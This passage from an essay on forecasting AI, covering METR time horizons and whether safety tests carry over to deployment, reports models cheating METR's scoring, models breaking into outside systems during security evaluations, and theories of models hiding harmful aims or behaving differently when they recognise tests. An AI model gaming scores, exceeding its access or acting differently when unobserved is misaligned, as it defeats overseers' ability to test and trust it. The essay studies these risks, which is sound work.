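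The tests would also miss a sharp bend above the largest run, or a shortage of good text that only a large run encounters. Loss is an average over many tokens, so an accurate forecast of it gives almost no information about rare behaviour. The models that researchers can afford to train for these tests are still far smaller than the ones they want to understand. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* estimates that its design saves a factor of 1.8 in compute at 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where its test run matched the curve. It then extends the law to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which it describes as the budget of a modern training run, and estimates a saving of a factor of 2.7. That budget is about 8,000 times the compute of the test run.

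## Trends in frontier AI and how far they can be extended

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more practical measure of a model's ability than its loss. A system's 50 per cent *time horizon* is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The human time indicates how hard a task is, and the system itself usually works on it for much less time.

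### From timed tasks to a single number

METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI systems then attempt each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that relates a system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

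p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first put the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would fail about 3 per cent of two-minute tasks, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

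A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January using a larger set of tasks. The revised doubling time was 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

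### Why the measure weakens at the top

To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Once a system completes nearly all the tasks, that length lies beyond the tested range, and the horizon is itself an extrapolation. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 take 8 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the length of the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

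Cheating makes this worse, because some systems exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR normally counts that as a failure. METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours under this rule, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (almost six years of full-time work). METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of progress even at the fastest of the three doubling times.

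The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times never changed by as much as 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope, and the slope matters more for a long extrapolation. At the fastest rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about 106 days, however distant the target.

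An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would take an average specialist longer than their listed times, and the true trend would be steeper. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its collection in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

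### From 16 hours to a work year

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every D days, growing from 16 hours to H hours takes D × log₂(H/16) days.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 88.6 days each | At 196.5 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 300 days | 665 days |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 617 days | 1,369 days |

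Extended from 8 May 2026, the day of METR's update, the trends reach a work month in March 2027 or March 2028, depending on the trend, and a work year in January 2028 or February 2030. These dates are also rough because the sixteen-hour starting point was a lower bound, and each extra doubling at the start would bring every date forward by one doubling time. Both trends also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

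The forecast for a work year extends this record by seven doublings, which is a long way. In METR's January table, the horizon rose by slightly less, 6.5 doublings, between the first version of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes).

The two trends have already had one short test. On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Astra launched on 3 September, 118 days after the May update. Over that time, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 on the faster trend and to 24 on the slower one. A work week is about 40 hours, so the faster trend did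 better, but the gap was small and METR had added much longer tasks in between. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a work month in April 2027 and a work year in May 2028.

### Tasks that are harder to check

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Applying the findings to a task unlike any of these is another hidden extrapolation, even if the task's length is well within the tested range. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several powers of ten.

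The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good.

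Records of everyday use give much shorter horizons than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time at research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the ratio stayed at 33, the trend would only be delayed by five doublings, or about a year and a half. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

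OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this dispute. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks completed by agents (models that use tools to work on their own) rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If we place each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale of length and draw METR's curve through the two points, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate at which it would take more than a year and a half to double.

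This suggests that Naam and METR disagree partly because they look at different success rates. The 80 per cent result is less reliable, since it extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. But a plausible reason for the difference is that an unclear request or a broken tool can make an agent fail a task of any length, and such failures lower the 80 per cent horizon more than the 50 per cent one. The mix of tasks also matters, since agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may also have given agents different work in October than in March.

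### Forecasts of slow and fast progress

People who expected AI progress to stay on its long-run path have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. She had started from the trend since 2019, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised that figure in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that her forecast was much too conservative. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, models reached the top of her range four months before the end of the year.

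Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored below 1 per cent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter tailored to OpenAI's models. The foundation does not regard even the higher score as proof of general intelligence. But either score shows that a forecaster who took the March result as a sign of a lasting limit would have been wrong within six months.

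Forecasts of very fast progress have missed in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80 per cent horizon reached 4 hours by the end of that year. When METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would be eight times better by December. The commenter was right, but the scenario was only a few months early, since Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. The gap has since grown. Naam says the scenario had systems completing tasks of several months by now, whereas METR's figure is a work week.

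A delay of a few months causes little error in the predicted horizon on a slow exponential, but soon causes a large one on a curve that keeps getting steeper. The scenario may have been more accurate about the pace of research than about the length of tasks, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi considers one recent estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario.

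### AI that speeds up AI research

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. It ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted.

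The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

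METR's finding still surprised some well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. OpenAI's progress, by contrast, looks closer to the old trend. The company tracks its progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a rise of 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

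Even a real doubling in the rate of progress would not show that growth is faster than exponential. If the line on a logarithmic chart becomes steeper once and then stays straight, growth is still exponential, but at a higher rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 30 per cent more research than the one before. If each doubling also makes research 20 per cent faster, the next one takes 8 per cent longer, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If each doubling makes research 45 per cent faster, the next one takes 10 per cent less time and progress accelerates. Nobody has published reliable values for the increase in research needed or for the speedup, and the redacted analysis of bottlenecks would have been relevant to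 both.

### Limits on power, chips, money and data

Growth could also slow because the inputs run short. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day, so that trend will break soon. Training budgets face a similar limit. If reinforcement learning takes 5 per cent of a developer's computing power, its share can grow tenfold, to 50 per cent, but cannot do so again. Once the share stops rising, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total supply of chips and electricity. Good training text is also scarce.

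A shortage could slow the trend without stopping it. Suppose the horizon rises as some power of the computing used, and computing has been growing fourfold each year. If computing then grows only twofold each year, the horizon takes twice as long to double but still grows exponentially. Forecasters should see some of these limits coming, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, but investors can change their minds much faster. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but its access covered only one company up to October 2026.

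Developers might also slow down deliberately. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and AI executives have called for a slowdown. The trend in public models would flatten if companies withheld their best systems, even if internal research continued without slowing.

### Three curves through the same points

METR fits an exponential because it has matched the record well and has few constants to estimate. Using data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used for population. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but much weaker evidence that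 there isn't one.

The main argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is feedback from AI research. Unlike a population, the horizon could also become infinite without anything physically impossible happening. If a system's success rate stopped falling with task length and stayed above half, it would have no 50 per cent point.

The three shapes in the table can look much alike at first. In each, the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles after 88.6 days. In the second column, every later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In the third, the horizon levels off at 200 hours.

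| Days after 16 hours | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 hours | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| 300 | 167 hours | 243 hours | 111 hours |
| 600 | 1,750 hours | 27,200 hours | 189 hours |

After 100 days the curves are indistinguishable. After 300 days the highest is 2.2 times the lowest. That gap is still within the error of a single measurement, because the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times METR's estimate. By 600 days the differences are very large, and the faster curve becomes infinite after 886 days.

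Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR does not say in advance which observations would make it abandon its exponential. He recommends a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. Leaving out its oscillations, the model is

log H = A + B(t_c − t)^m,

where H is the horizon, t is the date and t_c is a critical date at which the pattern must change. A, B and m are constants, with B negative. If m is 1, growth is exponential. If m is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates towards t_c, and the model fails if that date passes without a change. Runchey does not fit it to METR's data, because the series is too short to estimate all seven constants. He describes t_c as the date when the horizon stops being a meaningful number, but with m between 0 and 1 the horizon in this formula is still finite at t_c. Only its rate of growth becomes infinite.

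Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that we can settle the shape of progress in this way, because no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. For example, Naam says that about five points on the Epoch index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. A steady 14 points a year is therefore linear growth on the index but exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles every 130 days. Lewis's objection applies to claims about capability in general. It matters less for predicting when a system will complete 2,000-hour software tasks, because hours are then the quantity of interest.

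The most useful evidence for that narrower question would be how long each successive doubling took, measured on the same tasks at the same success rate, with unreleased models included. Constant doubling times would support an exponential, and doubling times that keep shrinking would support a faster curve. Lengthening doubling times would show a slowdown, but they would have to keep lengthening sharply to suggest a ceiling.

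The 3.6 months Faisal reports, or about 110 days, is longer than the 88.6 days METR found in January. The difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks in between, and its previous change of tasks moved the figure by 20 days. Researchers would also need to record spending and computing power to separate AI's own contribution from that of a larger budget.

These measurements will become more expensive as the horizon grows. To time one task that takes a month of work the same way it times shorter tasks, METR would have to pay several specialists for about a month each, and some of them would probably fail.

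## Safety conclusions carried from tested to untested AI models

A forecast of what AI models will be able to do doesn't establish how they will behave. Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, but a test may cover thousands of conversations, while users will have billions. The model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Much safety research uses models weaker than the ones that worry people most. Good behaviour in a test is stronger or weaker evidence for a conclusion depending on which of these differences apply.

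### Rats, mice and people

Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to find out what is poisonous to people. They test a chemical on rats because they cannot ethically test it on people, but if they already knew enough about people to be sure that rats were a good guide, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle, and Trott reviews his book about it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

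One simple approach is to assume that a result carries over unless we know of a relevant difference. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we then know of the fewest differences.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but something else might explain the correlation. Researchers therefore needed to know whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

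Researchers compared how aflatoxins cause cancer in mice, rats and people, concentrating on the steps where the species were likely to differ. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rats, a product of the aflatoxins then attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in a laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were a better guide to people than mice were, without giving anyone aflatoxins.

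Steel calls this method *comparative process tracing*. It escapes the circle because researchers can examine some steps in people even though they cannot run the whole experiment. But they have to know where differences are likely to arise, and they may miss one that nobody has thought of, a worry Stanford raised about theories. The comparison can also mislead. The human cells had more of the DNA damage than the rat cells, which suggests that rats understate the danger, but Trott notes that the human cells were in dishes and the rat cells were in living animals.

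Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a finding about one language model's inner workings to another model. He proposes five ways two mechanisms might correspond. They might do the same job, develop at a similar point in training, occupy similar positions in the network, interact with other parts in similar ways, or match particular structures among the model's parameters.

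Models that match in one respect may differ in others. Suppose researchers find the part of a small model that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and a part of a larger model that does the same job. If the larger model's part also responds to signs that the model is being tested, the small model's record is a poor guide to how the larger one will behave in use.

AI researchers can examine every parameter of a trained model and run as many experiments on it as they like, an advantage biologists lack. But before a model is trained, they have nothing to compare, whereas biologists can at least study cells in a dish. Process tracing is therefore more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to train it.

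### The dispute about stronger models

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thinks that findings about weaker models often hold for much stronger ones. He accepts that abilities can emerge abruptly, but argues that other findings have survived such changes. In 2013, for example, researchers discovered that tiny alterations to a picture can make a network misidentify it. Networks have changed greatly since, but as far as Steinhardt knew when he wrote, all of them had this weakness, and training on altered examples was the main partial remedy for all of them. Researchers also found around 2016 that a network first trained on a large body of data needs fewer examples to learn a new task. This effect later became so strong that language models could learn some tasks from a handful of examples.

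His other evidence comes from biology. Scientists in the phage group studied viruses that attack bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. Their work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, the foundation of genetic engineering. Much of what biologists learned about genes in single-celled bacteria also holds, with changes, in people, who have about 30 trillion cells.

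One objection is that bacteria and people share ancestors. Steinhardt replies that this did not make the phage group's success obvious at the time. He thinks some mechanism lies behind every finding that generalises far, but that people often recognise it only in hindsight. This makes his advice to look for the right generalisation hard to follow. One critic imagined aliens who had studied only bacteria and concluded that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by dividing in two. Steinhardt himself acknowledges a limit in *Appendix*, a companion essay, where he says findings in economics are notoriously hard to carry from one setting to another and asks whether machine learning is more like economics or physics.

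The findings that survived also concern how networks learn, not whether they behave well. Networks have remained vulnerable to altered pictures, which is a reason to expect that people will be able to manipulate future models too. More hopefully, Steinhardt predicts that networks trained on varied data will usually do something reasonable in unfamiliar situations. He rates them about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly as intended). He therefore expects that a model might learn one of a fairly small number of lessons from its training, including "do what people want" and "fool people into approving". He concedes that supervising a model's outputs may not be enough to tell these apart, and hopes that tools for inspecting its inner workings will be.

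Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, builds his argument on that difficulty. He imagines an investment fund that has always paid out 144 per cent of people's money after two years. Its spokesman says that future investors will get the same, and claims to rely on evidence alone. Yudkowsky answers that the record supports this prediction only if we add a theory, such as that the manager earns the returns honestly. If the manager were paying old investors with new investors' money, the record so far would look the same, but the fund would eventually collapse.

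Yudkowsky thinks that "AI has been safe so far" depends on an unstated theory in the same way. A weak model may behave well because it cannot plan anything harmful. A much stronger model with harmful aims may behave well because it knows what its developers want to see, until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

How much a clean test record should reassure us depends on how often a model that conceals bad aims would slip up. Suppose a good model passes every test, and a concealing model slips up in one test in a hundred. If the slips are independent, the concealing model has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 500 tests, so a clean record is about 150 times as likely from a good model. But if the concealing model slips up only once in 10,000 tests, it has a 95 per cent chance of passing all 500, and a clean record barely helps us tell the two models apart. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore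 stronger the less often a concealing model slips up.

Some critics complain that nobody holds the position criticized in the story. They say a sensible empiricist would look beyond the fund's own record, notice that most schemes offering such returns have been frauds, and keep away. This is good advice about investments, but it supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because deciding which past cases are comparable takes a theory. Choosing comparisons for a new kind of AI is much harder. The story shows only that a good record can mislead, so separate evidence is needed to show that AI models probably have harmful aims.

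In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a book that today's models have strange drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. That November Matthew Barnett and his co-authors replied that such stories of doom are unfalsifiable. They have a point, because a theory that allows for good behaviour now and disaster later gains no support from good behaviour now, though good behaviour does not refute it either. Progress depends on testing the theory's steps separately, such as whether models recognise tests and whether this changes what they do.

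In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky (2017) says he wants to hear about experiments before they happen, so that he can test his theories by predicting the results. But he worries that past a certain level of AI, people who cannot foresee a bad result will not survive to learn from it. Some readers defended early testing as a guard against elaborate theories and overconfidence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. People survived these errors and could respond to them, as defenders of testing would expect, but the errors also show that a test can do harm outside the laboratory.

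Others draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume to argue that we should trust experiments more than long arguments about AI. Hume held that we learn about causes from experience and cannot work them out by reason alone. He also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset the reasoning. Even if each step is probably right, the whole chain may not be, as with the ten-step problems used to explain emergent abilities. Anthropic has similarly said that it is hard to explore possible AI systems and the ways they might fail "from the armchair alone".

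This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster. The prediction that the next model will be safe also depends on several assumptions, including that the tests resemble real use and that training will work as it did before. Doubt should raise estimates of danger that are near zero, since they leave little room for error. Hume denied that reason can prove the future will resemble the past, so he offers no special support to someone who extrapolates from a good record.

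The number of steps in an argument also matters less than whether anyone has tested them. Boltzmann's derivation of the law of radiation took several steps, but each rested on physics that experiments had confirmed elsewhere. In arguments about very capable AI, few of the steps have such experimental support.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model gets through 1,000 conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, since a model with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 3 million failures.

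Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it usually refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They estimate this chance, p, for every query in the test, and look at how it rises among the riskiest queries. In their method, a query's score is

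ψ = −log(−log p).

They take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and draw a straight line through the points. Extending the line gives the score they expect from the riskiest query in a much larger set.

A straight line on this plot means log p shrinks towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds.

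| Number of queries | Riskiest query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but a billion queries would include some that elicit a harmful answer nearly half the time.

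To check the method, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict how risky the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86 per cent were when they went from 900 requests to 90,000.

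However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even an error that large made little difference to the absolute risk. Overestimating a risk is the more cautious error, and the forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

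Most of these forecasts were for the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Researchers tested whether a model given instructions for different jobs would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of these choices were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when none of the instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

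In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer forecasts. Their longest forecasts covered about three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, about twice as many as they tested, though they think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

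They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how extrapolation can fail even when this assumption holds. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to do something harmful. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while 10 billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. If these prompts act through a different mechanism from ordinary ones, scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about them, and no method of extrapolating from those scores can make up for the missing data.

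Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts that a public collection had marked as toxic, and asked how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had often forecast more accurately over a hundredfold gap. The prompts probably explain the difference, since one model following a single recipe writes less varied requests than real users do.

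Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. In one experiment, they told a model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. A powerful kind of attack made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a set of 891 usually contained some. Fine-tuning reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold for passwords that the model had not seen in training, and made leaks much rarer. Cartwright made a similar point about aeroplanes, which engineers build to fit the theories that work. But Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the kinds of attack they had trained on, so a new kind could still produce scores far from the line.

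*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the need to extrapolate by making failures more common. It alters the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from that version, and reduces the weight of each answer in proportion to how much rarer it is in the original model. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. This gives the chance of harm for a particular query, but a developer still has to know which queries users will send.

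### Models that recognise tests

A forecast from test queries is also unreliable if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A larger test then adds evidence only about its behavior in tests. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to identify which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). On the AUC, the measure that Tetlock and colleagues used for political forecasts, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest.

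Some of these tests may be easy to recognise for reasons that matter little to safety. Many were short exam-style questions, which ordinary users seldom ask. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues found that every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the choice of records can change the ranking. They measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether models do so unprompted or act on it.

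Still, imperfect recognition could spoil a test. Suppose a model misbehaved only when it was almost certain that a conversation was real. If its estimates of how real a conversation seems follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, an AUC of 0.89 would let it misbehave in about 9 per cent of real conversations but only one test in a thousand. At an AUC of 0.76, the same rate in tests would allow misbehaviour in about 2 per cent of real conversations. In either case, a clean record over 500 tests would be only about 1.6 times as likely from a model that never misbehaves as from this one. Li and colleagues did not find a model that behaves like this.

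Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about tests to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed behaviour relevant to safety. A model may behave worse, rather than better, in a test if it recognises a simulation in which nothing is at stake.

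*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cautions against treating evaluation awareness as a single trait. In open models, it found only weak links between detecting a test, changing behaviour and being easy to control. Only one of fifteen correlations was statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual threshold, although the paper describes this one as robust. A model that is very good at spotting tests may therefore behave no differently in them, so developers have to measure the change in behaviour separately.

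Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

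Developers still find models' remarks about being tested useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentions tests during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model's silence about tests is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

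Researchers can check whether a model distinguishes tests from real use by examining its internal signals instead of relying on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of six models and could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this internal distinction grows with model size along a power law in four model families. If that trend continues, tests will become less trustworthy as models get larger, unless the tests also become more realistic.

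Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make tests of new models resemble real use by taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that this left traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even when they replaced up to nine messages.

Convincing tests are harder to build for the tasks that matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. However realistic the details, a model could reasonably suspect a test because nobody would give it such a task. This is Steel's circle again, because the best way to make the test convincing is to copy records of real use, which will not exist until someone has already trusted a model with the work.

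## Working rules for treating a conclusion as provisional

Like AI developers, drug makers and power engineers have to trust something before it has a long record of use. They have set numerical limits on how far anyone may extrapolate.

### Shelf lives

Companies often sell tablets with a three-year shelf life without having tested any for that long. They store a few batches under normal conditions, measure them every few months and extend the trend. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, limits how far the trend can be extended. ICH's *Evaluation of Stability Data* (Q1E) allows a shelf life of up to twice the period of long-term data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. Twelve months of data can therefore support a shelf life of 24 months, but 36 months of data can support only 48.

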